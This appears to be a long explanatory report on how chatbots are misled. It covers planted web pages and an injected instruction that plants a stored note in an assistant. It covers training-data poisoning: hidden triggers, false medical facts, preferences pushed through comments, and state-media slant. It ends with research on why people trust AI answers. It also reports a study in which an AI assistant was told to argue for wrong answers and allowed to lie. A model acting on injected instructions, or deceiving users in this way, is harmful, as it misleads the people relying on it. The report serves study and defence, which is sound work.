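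This attack combines prompt injection with poisoning, since the page gives an instruction once and the stored note then affects later answers. It also gets past defences that check only the pages used for the current answer. An assistant could record where each note came from and refuse to save anything from a web page unless the user agrees. Users who can see their assistant's notes can delete a planted one, but only if they think to check.

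### Corroboration

The obvious remedy for a false page is to check it against others. In the invented webs, several independent articles supported each true answer, while the false claim usually appeared in only one, so a model that looked for agreement between sources would have done well. Shah and Ozgur point out that developers can build this check into an agent's procedure, whereas people have to remember to do it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that users can usually get a better answer by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again.

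Agreement between sources adds evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose four articles give the same figure, and each was three times as likely to give it if it was true as if it was false. If their authors worked independently, the four articles favour the figure by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1. A fifth article that favours a different figure by 10 to 1 would still leave the first figure ahead by about 8 to 1. But if all four articles copied the same press release, they favour their figure by only 3 to 1, and the fifth article would put the other figure ahead by about 3 to 1.

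An attacker can exploit a chatbot that counts pages without checking where their information came from. The Pravda network's 150 sites can look like 150 sources, although they mostly copy the same few outlets. Claude took a better approach in its answer about Volnoye, treating all the reports it had found as one source because they all went back to Russia's defence ministry.

### Weighting sources

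A developer can also make a chatbot trust some sites more than others, or exclude some altogether. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 answers with and without it. Without the list, 30 of the answers involved material from those sites, and with it only one did. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way, in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that blocking a site does little if the same claim is available elsewhere.

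The Insider reports that ChatGPT cited an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster under EU sanctions, that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted. The Pravda network keeps adding domains, so a list of its sites soon goes out of date.

A list of approved sources would be harder to evade. But it would favour large, established outlets over honest local ones, and a local reporter may be the only person who can refute a false story about a small town. Whoever compiled the list would also gain much influence over what chatbots tell people. A less strict version would let a chatbot use unfamiliar sites but require stronger confirmation before it stated their claims as fact.

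### Saying when evidence is thin

Comparing or weighting sources won't produce the right answer when no reliable sources exist yet, which is a good reason for chatbots to flag thin sourcing, as Brandt advises. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass their data-void warnings on to chatbots. They also recommend that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids before someone exploits them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating AI summaries for them.

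A warning has to come early, be specific and appear consistently. "The only source for this is an anonymous video posted yesterday" helps a reader much more than a reminder that AI can make mistakes. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, the answers ranged from a statement that there was no evidence to an unqualified yes, so whether a user got a warning depended largely on chance.

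Too many warnings would also be a problem, because people would learn to ignore them. A developer could set a threshold by deciding how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and admitting uncertainty scores 0, a chatbot with probability *p* of being right should answer only if *p* − 3(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* must be above 75%.

This rule depends on the chatbot accurately estimating how likely it is to be right. GPT-4o was 90% confident in the $8.7 million fine, so it would have easily cleared the threshold. Shah and Ozgur therefore suggest training that penalises confident wrong answers and includes manipulated search results. They didn't test either idea, and a model that learned to discount one kind of planted page might still rely on another kind.

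## Can material planted in training data change what a model says?

Text that gets into a model's training data can affect a chatbot's answers for longer than a planted web page, which affects them only while search engines keep returning it. The model can repeat what it learned without searching, so the reader has no link to check, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove the effect.

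Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker who posts text online has to get it past the developer's filters into the pretraining data, and its effect has to survive post-training.

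Text planted in training data could install a hidden trigger that sets off odd behaviour, teach the model a false fact about one topic, or slant its answers on a whole subject. The best-known result, that about 250 documents are enough, applies only to hidden triggers.

### Hidden triggers

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model that learns from 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that an attacker can plant a simple trigger with far less. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned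 documents into the training data. Each document began with some ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens.

The number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. With 250 documents, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack didn't work with 100. The 250 documents totalled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

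The experiment is good evidence about simple triggers but weak evidence about beliefs. An artificial trigger word appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so no other document trains the model to respond to it differently. If someone instead planted 250 pages claiming that a vaccine causes infertility, the training data would also include thousands of pages saying it doesn't, and the experiment had no equivalent of those pages. A false belief would also have to affect answers to ordinary questions, whereas the gibberish appears only after a word that hardly anyone would type.

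Anthropic's team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They say nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, and they didn't test whether the trigger survived post-training. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), reports that a trigger for gibberish survived post-training when the poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the data.

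Someone who wanted to suppress information about a dissident could try using the dissident's name as the trigger, so that a chatbot would write nonsense whenever a user asked about them. However, a real name also appears in ordinary documents, which would teach the model to respond normally. So the attacker would probably need more than 250 documents, and might need more for a more famous person.

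### Getting into the data

Anthropic also points out that attackers' main difficulty has been getting their text into the training data, whatever the number of documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely attackers are to succeed through one route, the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated the attack on archived pages and posted nothing on live sites.

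Of about 182,000 archived pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the data. Graf and colleagues consider that many attempts feasible with automated posting.

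The attack is probably harder than that comparison suggests. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the 420,000 in the trigger experiment. Real sites may also block automated comments. But the estimate covers pages chosen at random, and an attacker could focus on those that accept comments.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. Readable falsehoods are therefore easier to get into the data than gibberish, although it is probably harder to get a model to state them as true.

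### False facts and preferences

The best-known test of planted falsehoods is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The researchers used AI to generate 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours, then put some of them into The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. In one experiment, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The model produced 4.8% more harmful content, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

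This result is causal, because the researchers controlled what went into the data. The effect was much weaker than that of the gibberish trigger. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, a model that had given harmful answers 10% of the time would now give them about 10.5% of the time. That could still matter for a medical chatbot with millions of users. The researchers also assumed that the articles had already got past a developer's filters.

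Standard medical tests did not reveal the poisoning. A test of 1,000 questions might include only five about vaccines, so getting all five wrong would lower the score by just half a percentage point. Alber and colleagues instead compared the model's answers with a database of known medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work. The method works whether a false statement comes from poisoning or from an ordinary mistake, but it needs a reliable database on the subject, and none exists for breaking news.

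Graf and colleagues tested preferences instead of facts by training small models on data containing planted comments that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the favoured answer than to the same answer with the names swapped. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the rate rose from 52.5% to 71.5% when the comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Even at 0.001%, it rose to 63.7%.

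Most of this shift disappeared in post-training. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 3 percentage points of its 19-point shift, while the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 7 of its 19. If the trend continues, similar planted comments would have little effect on commercial models, which are far larger. But nobody has tested that, and developers post-train their models in many different ways.

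For preferences too, the amount of planted text may matter more than its share of the training data. About 260,000 planted tokens shifted the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points before post-training. About 284,000 shifted a 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although it had learned from 11 times as much text. These are only two comparisons, and the models also differed in size, so the pattern needs further testing before it can be considered a finding.

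### A general slant

A government that controls its country's news can fill much of the web with its own view of events, and models then learn from that web. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six studies, five of them about China, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They looked for "state-coordinated" media, meaning news that the government scripts for many outlets to publish, and articles from the Communist Party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo.

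| What the researchers did | Result | What kind of evidence it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searched the training collection CulturaX for matching text | 3.1 million Chinese documents matched (1.64%) | A count, which shows presence but not effect |
| Gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases | The models completed 3–10% of them | An indirect sign that the models had seen the phrases |
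| Trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional state media | With 6,400 documents, its Chinese answers were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time | Causal, for this model |
| Asked a commercial model the same questions in Chinese and English | Human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs | Causal for the language of the question, but not for the training data |
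| Repeated the comparison with real users' questions | The same pattern | The same |
| Compared answers about 37 countries in English and the local language | Local-language answers favoured the government more where media freedom was low | Correlational |

The 1.64% is an average over all subjects. Among documents that mentioned Chinese political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. The overall rate was 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia, a source that developers value highly.

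The experiment with Llama 2 is the strongest evidence that such text can change a model. The "nearly 80%" is how often the retrained model gave the more favourable answer, so 50% would mean no change. It doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were. To check that the model wasn't just reacting to more Chinese text, Waight and colleagues also trained versions on other state-controlled news and on general Chinese web pages. Scripted news had the largest effect and general web pages the smallest. The slant also spread to answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

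These documents were concentrated at the end of the model's training. In a commercial model's training data, state media would be mixed with billions of other pages, and later text might weaken its effect, as clean text weakened the German trigger. The 6,400 figure is therefore not an estimate of how many documents a government would have to publish to change a commercial chatbot's answers.

The commercial audits, by contrast, test products that people use, but the researchers couldn't change what those products had learned. The 75.3% result came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and nine judges compared its answers without knowing which language the question had been in. On questions that weren't about China, the judges' choices were close to chance, so the model wasn't simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

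Training on state media is a plausible cause, but there are others. Censors delete criticism and people avoid writing it, so even private blogs in Chinese may be kinder to the government than English ones. Post-training may also differ between languages. The same explanations could apply to the 37 countries, which the researchers chose because at least 70% of the speakers of one language live in each. A direct test, which only a few companies could afford, would be to train a commercial-sized model twice, once with the state media and once without, and compare the answers.

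The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers have since repeated the core studies on newer models. All the newer models they tested still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, so the slant has persisted through about two years of model improvements. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language tended to be less pro-government where the press was freer, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

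The newer models also completed many more of the state-media phrases, but they completed more phrases from ordinary web pages too. Larger models memorise more of everything, so the increase doesn't by itself mean that state media has become more influential. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers about China in both languages. Its slant in English is harder to attribute to the Chinese-language web alone, and its developer's choices may have contributed.

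### Languages with little text

A language's exposure to planted material depends partly on how much other text it has in the training data. Suppose a government publishes 20,000 articles. They would make up 9% of the total in a language with 200,000 other pages, but only 0.02% in a language with 100 million. Graf and colleagues raise the same concern about planted comments, which could more easily make up a large share of the text in a language that has little of it.

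Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how large the difference is in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a collection of web text that developers use for training. WorldStateMedia includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether the government controls each outlet's editorial decisions. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

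| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |

State media account for only 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because both languages have so much other text. A large share isn't harmful in itself, as the Norwegian figure shows, since an independent public broadcaster can supply much of the best writing in a small language. But a developer who wants a model to speak Uyghur or Khmer has few other sources of text if the government controls the main publishers.

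The figures describe the training data but don't measure its effect on a model. A model may learn about an event from English pages and then describe it in Khmer, which could offset some of the local slant. The results from the 37 countries suggest this doesn't always happen.

The Chinese figure of 0.2% is also lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but the two studies used different collections and methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for matching text on any site. Much of the state's material probably reaches models through newspapers, apps and ordinary web pages that reprint it. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes this recirculation in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

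Repeated articles in the collections add to the effect. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. If Li and colleagues had also removed duplicates between crawls, the 118 million articles would have shrunk to 58 million. Training a model on the whole collection would therefore expose it to many of the articles more than once.

### Is state media an attack?

Most state media doesn't count as poisoning, because governments wrote it to persuade people, not to change a model's output. Much of it predates chatbots, and governments published it openly under their own names. Waight and colleagues suspect the slant is a by-product of how developers train models. Stewart says governments' efforts to shape public debate can influence models "sometimes unintentionally".

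The Pravda network's articles look as if someone wrote them for machines, but nobody has shown that they changed what a model learned in training. There is good evidence that text from Chinese state media can change a model, though little evidence that anyone published it for that purpose.

State media that reaches training data without any intent to influence models can arguably be treated like material planted on purpose. A reader of a state newspaper can see who publishes it, but a chatbot gives the same message without naming the publisher. Stewart says models "separate the message from the messenger". The reader loses that information whether or not the government intended it. A government that learns of the effect could also start to publish with models in mind, without changing anything an outsider could see. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix,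 2026) quotes a passage in which Waight and colleagues raise this possibility.

It seems more useful to reserve the term "attack" for deliberately planted text and to treat ordinary state media as a bias in the data. If any government text that influences a model counted as an attack, the term would also cover the BBC, public health agencies and every ministry's press office. Defences against planted text are designed to detect fake accounts, suspicious comments or hidden instructions, and a state newspaper has none of these, so a developer who wants to reduce its influence has to decide how much of it to include in the training data.

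### Filtering, and who decides

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) documents unusually well how the Latvian company Tilde tried to remove propaganda from the training data for TildeOpen, its model for 34 European languages. Tilde first excluded websites on blacklists of banned propaganda sites, drawing on the work of regulators such as Latvia's media council. The remaining data still contained strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian material, so the company used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic and deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

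The second step addresses a weakness of blacklists, which miss copies of an article on unlisted sites. If the figures for Chinese are any guide, the copies may greatly outnumber the originals. But the software grouped documents by the words they contain, and an article that condemns the invasion of Ukraine uses many of the same words as one that defends it. The filter therefore probably removed writing by independent Russian journalists, Ukrainians who write in Russian, and gay Russians describing their own lives, along with the propaganda. The model has to rely more on training data in other languages for these subjects.

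It is also unclear how much the filter changed the model's answers. Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with similar models on five standard benchmarks, which cover grammar, reading comprehension and general or exam knowledge. A model could do well on all five and still repeat the Kremlin's account of the war. A better test would be to train two small models, one with the deleted documents and one without, and ask both about Crimea in Russian.

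Tilde applied the topic filter only to Russian text. TildeOpen also supports Serbian, and government-controlled outlets supply nearly 7% of the Serbian Latin-script pages in FineWeb, one of the collections Tilde used. As a Latvian company, Tilde has good reasons to worry most about Russia, but its choice shows how a filter reflects the concerns of its builders.

A developer could avoid choosing topics by removing every outlet that an independent monitor classes as government-controlled. Li and colleagues took their labels from one such monitor, State Media Monitor, which in 2025 moved the US Agency for Global Media from "independent" to "controlled". The agency runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. A filter based on the 2025 labels would delete both outlets' entire archives, including everything they published while the monitor considered them independent. It would also delete Al Jazeera,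 which the monitor classes as controlled by Qatar.

The same relabelling affects the trend Li and colleagues report for English. Using the 2025 labels for every year, they found that controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. With the 2022 labels it rose from 33% to 82%, so most of the increase is real. Part of the cause is that in 2024 many independent publishers began to block the crawlers that collect training data, while controlled outlets mostly didn't. State media made up only about 0.2% of English pages by then, but this shows that publishers can shift the balance of the data without any decision by a developer.

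Developers also have less drastic options than deleting text. They could keep one copy of each scripted article instead of hundreds, which would reduce the effect of repetition without banning any outlet. For a small language, they could pay for translations or license books to add other points of view. Someone would still have to choose the books, and neither method would remove the slant completely.

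Outsiders can check the choice of training data, whoever makes it, only if they know what was chosen. Tilde published its method, so people can criticise it. The developers of most commercial models don't reveal their training data, and Waight and colleagues had to infer part of it from the phrases that the models could complete. Graf and colleagues note that disclosure also helps attackers, who can study a published filter and write text that passes it. A published filter would still help with ordinary state media, whose publishers aren't trying to get past it.

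## Why do people accept what these systems show them?

People often believe what these systems show them, mostly for good reasons. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

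### Relying on others

Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose Anna has studied a question and Ben hasn't. Ben can reasonably accept her conclusion if he has good reasons to think that she has good reasons for it. His reasons are about Anna, for example that she has done the necessary research. If Ben insisted on working everything out alone, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

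Someone who can't judge the evidence can't fully judge the expert either. Hardwig thinks that a layperson who asks good questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. The layperson could ask other experts about an expert, but would then depend on them too. Other philosophers reply that laypeople aren't so helpless, because they can look at an expert's past record or check whether other experts agree.

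People judge reliability by cues, which are visible signs that tend to accompany reliable information. Suppose 90% of reliable pages on a topic appear high in the search results, but only 30% of unreliable ones do. A high position is then evidence that a page is reliable, because reliable pages are three times as likely to have one. If an attacker raises the share of unreliable pages that appear high in the results to 90%, a high position is no longer evidence of reliability, but readers who haven't noticed the change will go on trusting it as before.

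### Position in search results

The best-known experiments on search rankings are the five that Epstein and Robertson (2015) ran with a total of 4,556 undecided voters, reported in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact*. Each of the first three involved 102 people from San Diego and was based on the 2010 election for Australian prime minister, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Participants read short biographies of the two candidates, stated a preference, used a mock search engine and then chose again. The search engine gave everyone the same 30 web pages but, for some, ranked those favouring one candidate first. Biased rankings shifted preferences by 20% or more.

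That percentage is the increase in the number of people who chose the favoured side, not the share of participants who changed their minds. In a later experiment, reported in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024), 124 of 246 people held the favoured view of AI before searching and 155 held it afterwards. That is a 25% increase, but the share of participants who held the view rose by only about 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%.

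The table shows how the reported increases would change an evenly divided group. The election results come from *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), for which Epstein, Robertson and colleagues used the 2015 British election and recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries.

| Topic and condition | Increase in supporters of the favoured side | An even split becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
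| British election, no warning | 39.0% | 70 to 30 |
| British election, banner warning of bias | 22.1% | 61 to 39 |
| British election, banner plus a mark on each result | 13.8% | 57 to 43 |
| Whether AI is useful or dangerous | 25.0% | 63 to 37 |
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 30.9% | 65 to 35 |
| Whether people are born gay | 17.8% | 59 to 41 |

Warnings reduced the effect, but only alternating the results between the two candidates removed it. In one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias without a warning shifted even further than the rest. Perhaps people who read the results most carefully were more likely to notice the bias and also more exposed to it.

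These figures are probably close to the largest effect rankings can have, because many participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, they couldn't change the search query, and the researchers asked for their preferences straight after the search. The effect was smaller in a real election whose candidates most participants already knew, according to Pacific Standard's *How Search Engine Rankings Affect Which Politicians People Vote For*. Epstein took part in all the studies in the table.

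An independent study casts doubt on the usual explanation. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues showed 364 people ten search results on a debated topic, five for and five against, and varied only the order. About 70% changed their view at least slightly, but the average size of the change didn't depend on the order. The researchers suggest that people adopt the majority view among the pages they read. In the earlier experiments, the whole first page could favour one candidate, so people who read only that page saw only one side.

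However, the main test by Draws and colleagues measured how far people's attitudes moved, but not in which direction. If a balanced order moved people one point in either direction, and a biased order moved everyone one point in the same direction, the test would show no difference. Their participants also explored lower-ranked results more than most searchers do.

If the explanation is right, an attacker who wants to persuade people has to fill most of the first page of results, which is hard on a well-covered topic but easy in a data void. The AI agents described earlier were more easily misled than people, often by a single false article ranked first.

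### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the original experiment, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time. The average rating of these repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, with increases for both true and false statements, while the ratings of new statements stayed about the same.

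The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, because there are many ways to get a fact wrong and people mostly repeat the right one. But knowing the correct fact doesn't always protect people. In a 2015 study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, repetition made people more likely to accept that a sari is the pleated skirt that Scots wear, even when they knew it was called a kilt.

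Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that seeing a false news headline once made people rate it as more accurate later, even if it had carried a warning. Repetition didn't make a claim as absurd as "The earth is a perfect square" seem more accurate.

Each repetition has a small effect, but coordinated accounts can repeat a claim with little effort, and a chatbot that mentions it adds another exposure. Operators may also gain by varying the message. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* describes how people's opinions shift further as they see more content with a similar bias. Unlike the effect of repetition, which comes from familiarity with one statement, this effect comes from a series of biased messages.

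### Visible popularity

A like count shows readers that other people approved of a post. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether this changes judgments, using a news site where users vote on one another's comments. From about 101,000 comments, they chose some at random and gave each a single fake positive vote as soon as it was posted. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for the comment, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Fake negative votes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

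The experiment measured approval rather than belief. Avram and colleagues (2020) came closer to measuring belief with a game that showed players news posts with randomly generated engagement counts. When a post from an unreliable source had a higher count, players were more likely to share or like it and less likely to check it. Players may be more careful with their own accounts, though, because choices in a game have no consequences.

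Fake engagement can influence the recommender and then the person who sees the post. This gives operators a reason to inflate view counts, as Russian operators reportedly did before the 2026 midterms, even on a platform that doesn't use view counts to rank posts.

### Fluent, confident answers

Because chatbots usually sound fluent and confident whether or not they are right, readers can't judge an answer by its tone.

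In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as accepting an AI's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

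In three experiments, some participants solving puzzles could consult a chatbot that was right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In one experiment, with 359 people, those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. The 79.8% covers only puzzles on which people used the chatbot, so it may leave out many who were already sure of their answer. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 people, participants accepted 73.2% of the wrong answers and overruled 19.7%, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

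A 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants received both together, so the result doesn't show which one helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback by itself. Participants answered 30 difficult questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

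| Assistant's earlier record | Persuaded people, with feedback | Persuaded people, without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned which of the two assistants to trust when they got feedback, but otherwise treated them much the same. This is a serious problem with political rumours, because a voter may not learn that an answer was false until after the election, if ever.

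Even with feedback, people struggled when they had little idea of the answer. The first experiment ended by asking each participant a question they felt especially unsure about. An assistant that had been wrong all four times before still persuaded 61% of the people who used it, although about 40% might have switched by chance. Across all participants, confidence on that last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 47%. False arguments were also about as persuasive as true ones.

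The participants were psychology students, and an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to mislead its users. But a chatbot that has read a planted page may defend the false claim just as fluently. In a later experiment in the same paper, AI assistants were also more persuasive than human advisers (83% against 65%).

Shorter AI answers have smaller effects. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Compared with a page without a summary, a summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes in its direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than the middle had a smaller additional effect on attitudes, but no clear effect on what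 people intended to do or which policies they supported.

### Checking the sources

Few people open the source links that should make AI answers safer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, users clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after the researchers adjusted for query type and each user's habits, but the study can't show that the overviews caused it. Many users who didn't click may have asked something too trivial to check.

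People check answers more when the task encourages it, but some check far more than others. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, depending mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots rather than on the answer itself. Those who did check made little use of the chatbot's own links, which accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

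Checking the chatbot's answers with another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary web pages wasn't. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions with misleading search results and took the chatbot's wrong answers from those results. A person who checks a planted claim in a data void has much the same problem, because the search results may repeat the claim.

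The half of the participants whose chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" also agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used a version with a neutral tone. According to research reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026), explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, whereas sources help them reject wrong answers.

### What a missing label implies

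An imperfect detector can make the falsehoods it misses more believable. If a platform labels some false stories, readers may assume that it has checked the others and found them true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the implied truth effect. They showed Americans a mixture of true and false headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those with a warning but rose to 36.2% for those without.

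Labels therefore have to cover enough false stories to do more good than harm. If they cover a fraction *f* of false stories, people would share 16.1*f* + 36.2(1 − *f*) per cent of them overall. This is below 29.8% only if *f* is more than about 32%. On X before the midterms, NewsGuard found notes on only about 7% of the false claims it examined.

That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because readers should infer less from a missing label when labels are rare. Suppose half of all stories are false. If a platform labels 40% of the false ones, the chance that an unlabelled story is false drops from 50% to 37.5%. If it labels 7%, the chance drops only to about 48%. The danger is greatest when a detector catches many ordinary falsehoods and readers come to rely on it, because they are then more likely to believe a false story that an attacker gets past it. When the researchers also marked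 some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, presumably because readers no longer took a missing label to mean that a story had passed a check.

### Dismissing genuine evidence

People who know that convincing fakes exist can also reject real evidence. This gives an advantage to people caught doing wrong, which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Some responses claimed that the story was false or misleading and that nobody can know what is true any more. Others blamed political opponents and asked supporters to stand by the politician.

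Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, and helped more than an apology or silence. They were largely ineffective when participants saw a video. The denials didn't reduce general trust in the media, so the benefit to the politician didn't depend on making people doubt all news.

Video may no longer offer the same protection. The experiments took place before realistic video generators were widely available, when the claim that a video was fake was harder to believe. The politicians in them also gave no evidence for that claim. Today they could cite a detector's false positive or a forged watermark as technical evidence. Repeating the video experiments with and without such evidence would show how much has changed.

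### Doubting too much

People seem less gullible in tests of news judgment than in much of the evidence so far. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering about 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, by more than one standard deviation, and were somewhat more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. The experiments may encourage this caution, since they ask people to judge accuracy and often show them as many false stories as true ones.

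Excessive doubt can cause more errors than credulity when most news is true. Suppose a person reads 1,000 stories, of which 50 are false, and believes 30% of the false ones and rejects 20% of the true ones. That is 15 mistakes from believing too much and 190 from doubting too much. If a campaign about fakes made this person reject another tenth of both kinds, it would prevent 5 mistakes and cause 95. (One believed falsehood may do more damage than many doubted facts, so the totals don't settle which problem is worse.)

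Some people also doubt AI too much. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the people who checked everything wrongly assumed that all the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Visible mistakes increase this doubt. In *Position*, a paper on attacks against people who make decisions with AI, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that obvious errors can limit an attack, because users who notice a few of them stop relying on the system and the attacker can no longer influence them. In their simulations, which used no human participants, more frequent attacks weren't always more effective, and it helped to wait until users had come to trust the system.

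The results from Jones and colleagues partly support this. Over the first four conversations with feedback, the assistant that was always wrong became less successful at persuading people who disagreed with it, with its success rate falling from 56% to 35%. But most participants still followed it on the last question, where they had little confidence in their own answer. Seeing an assistant's errors may therefore protect people less on subjects they know little about.

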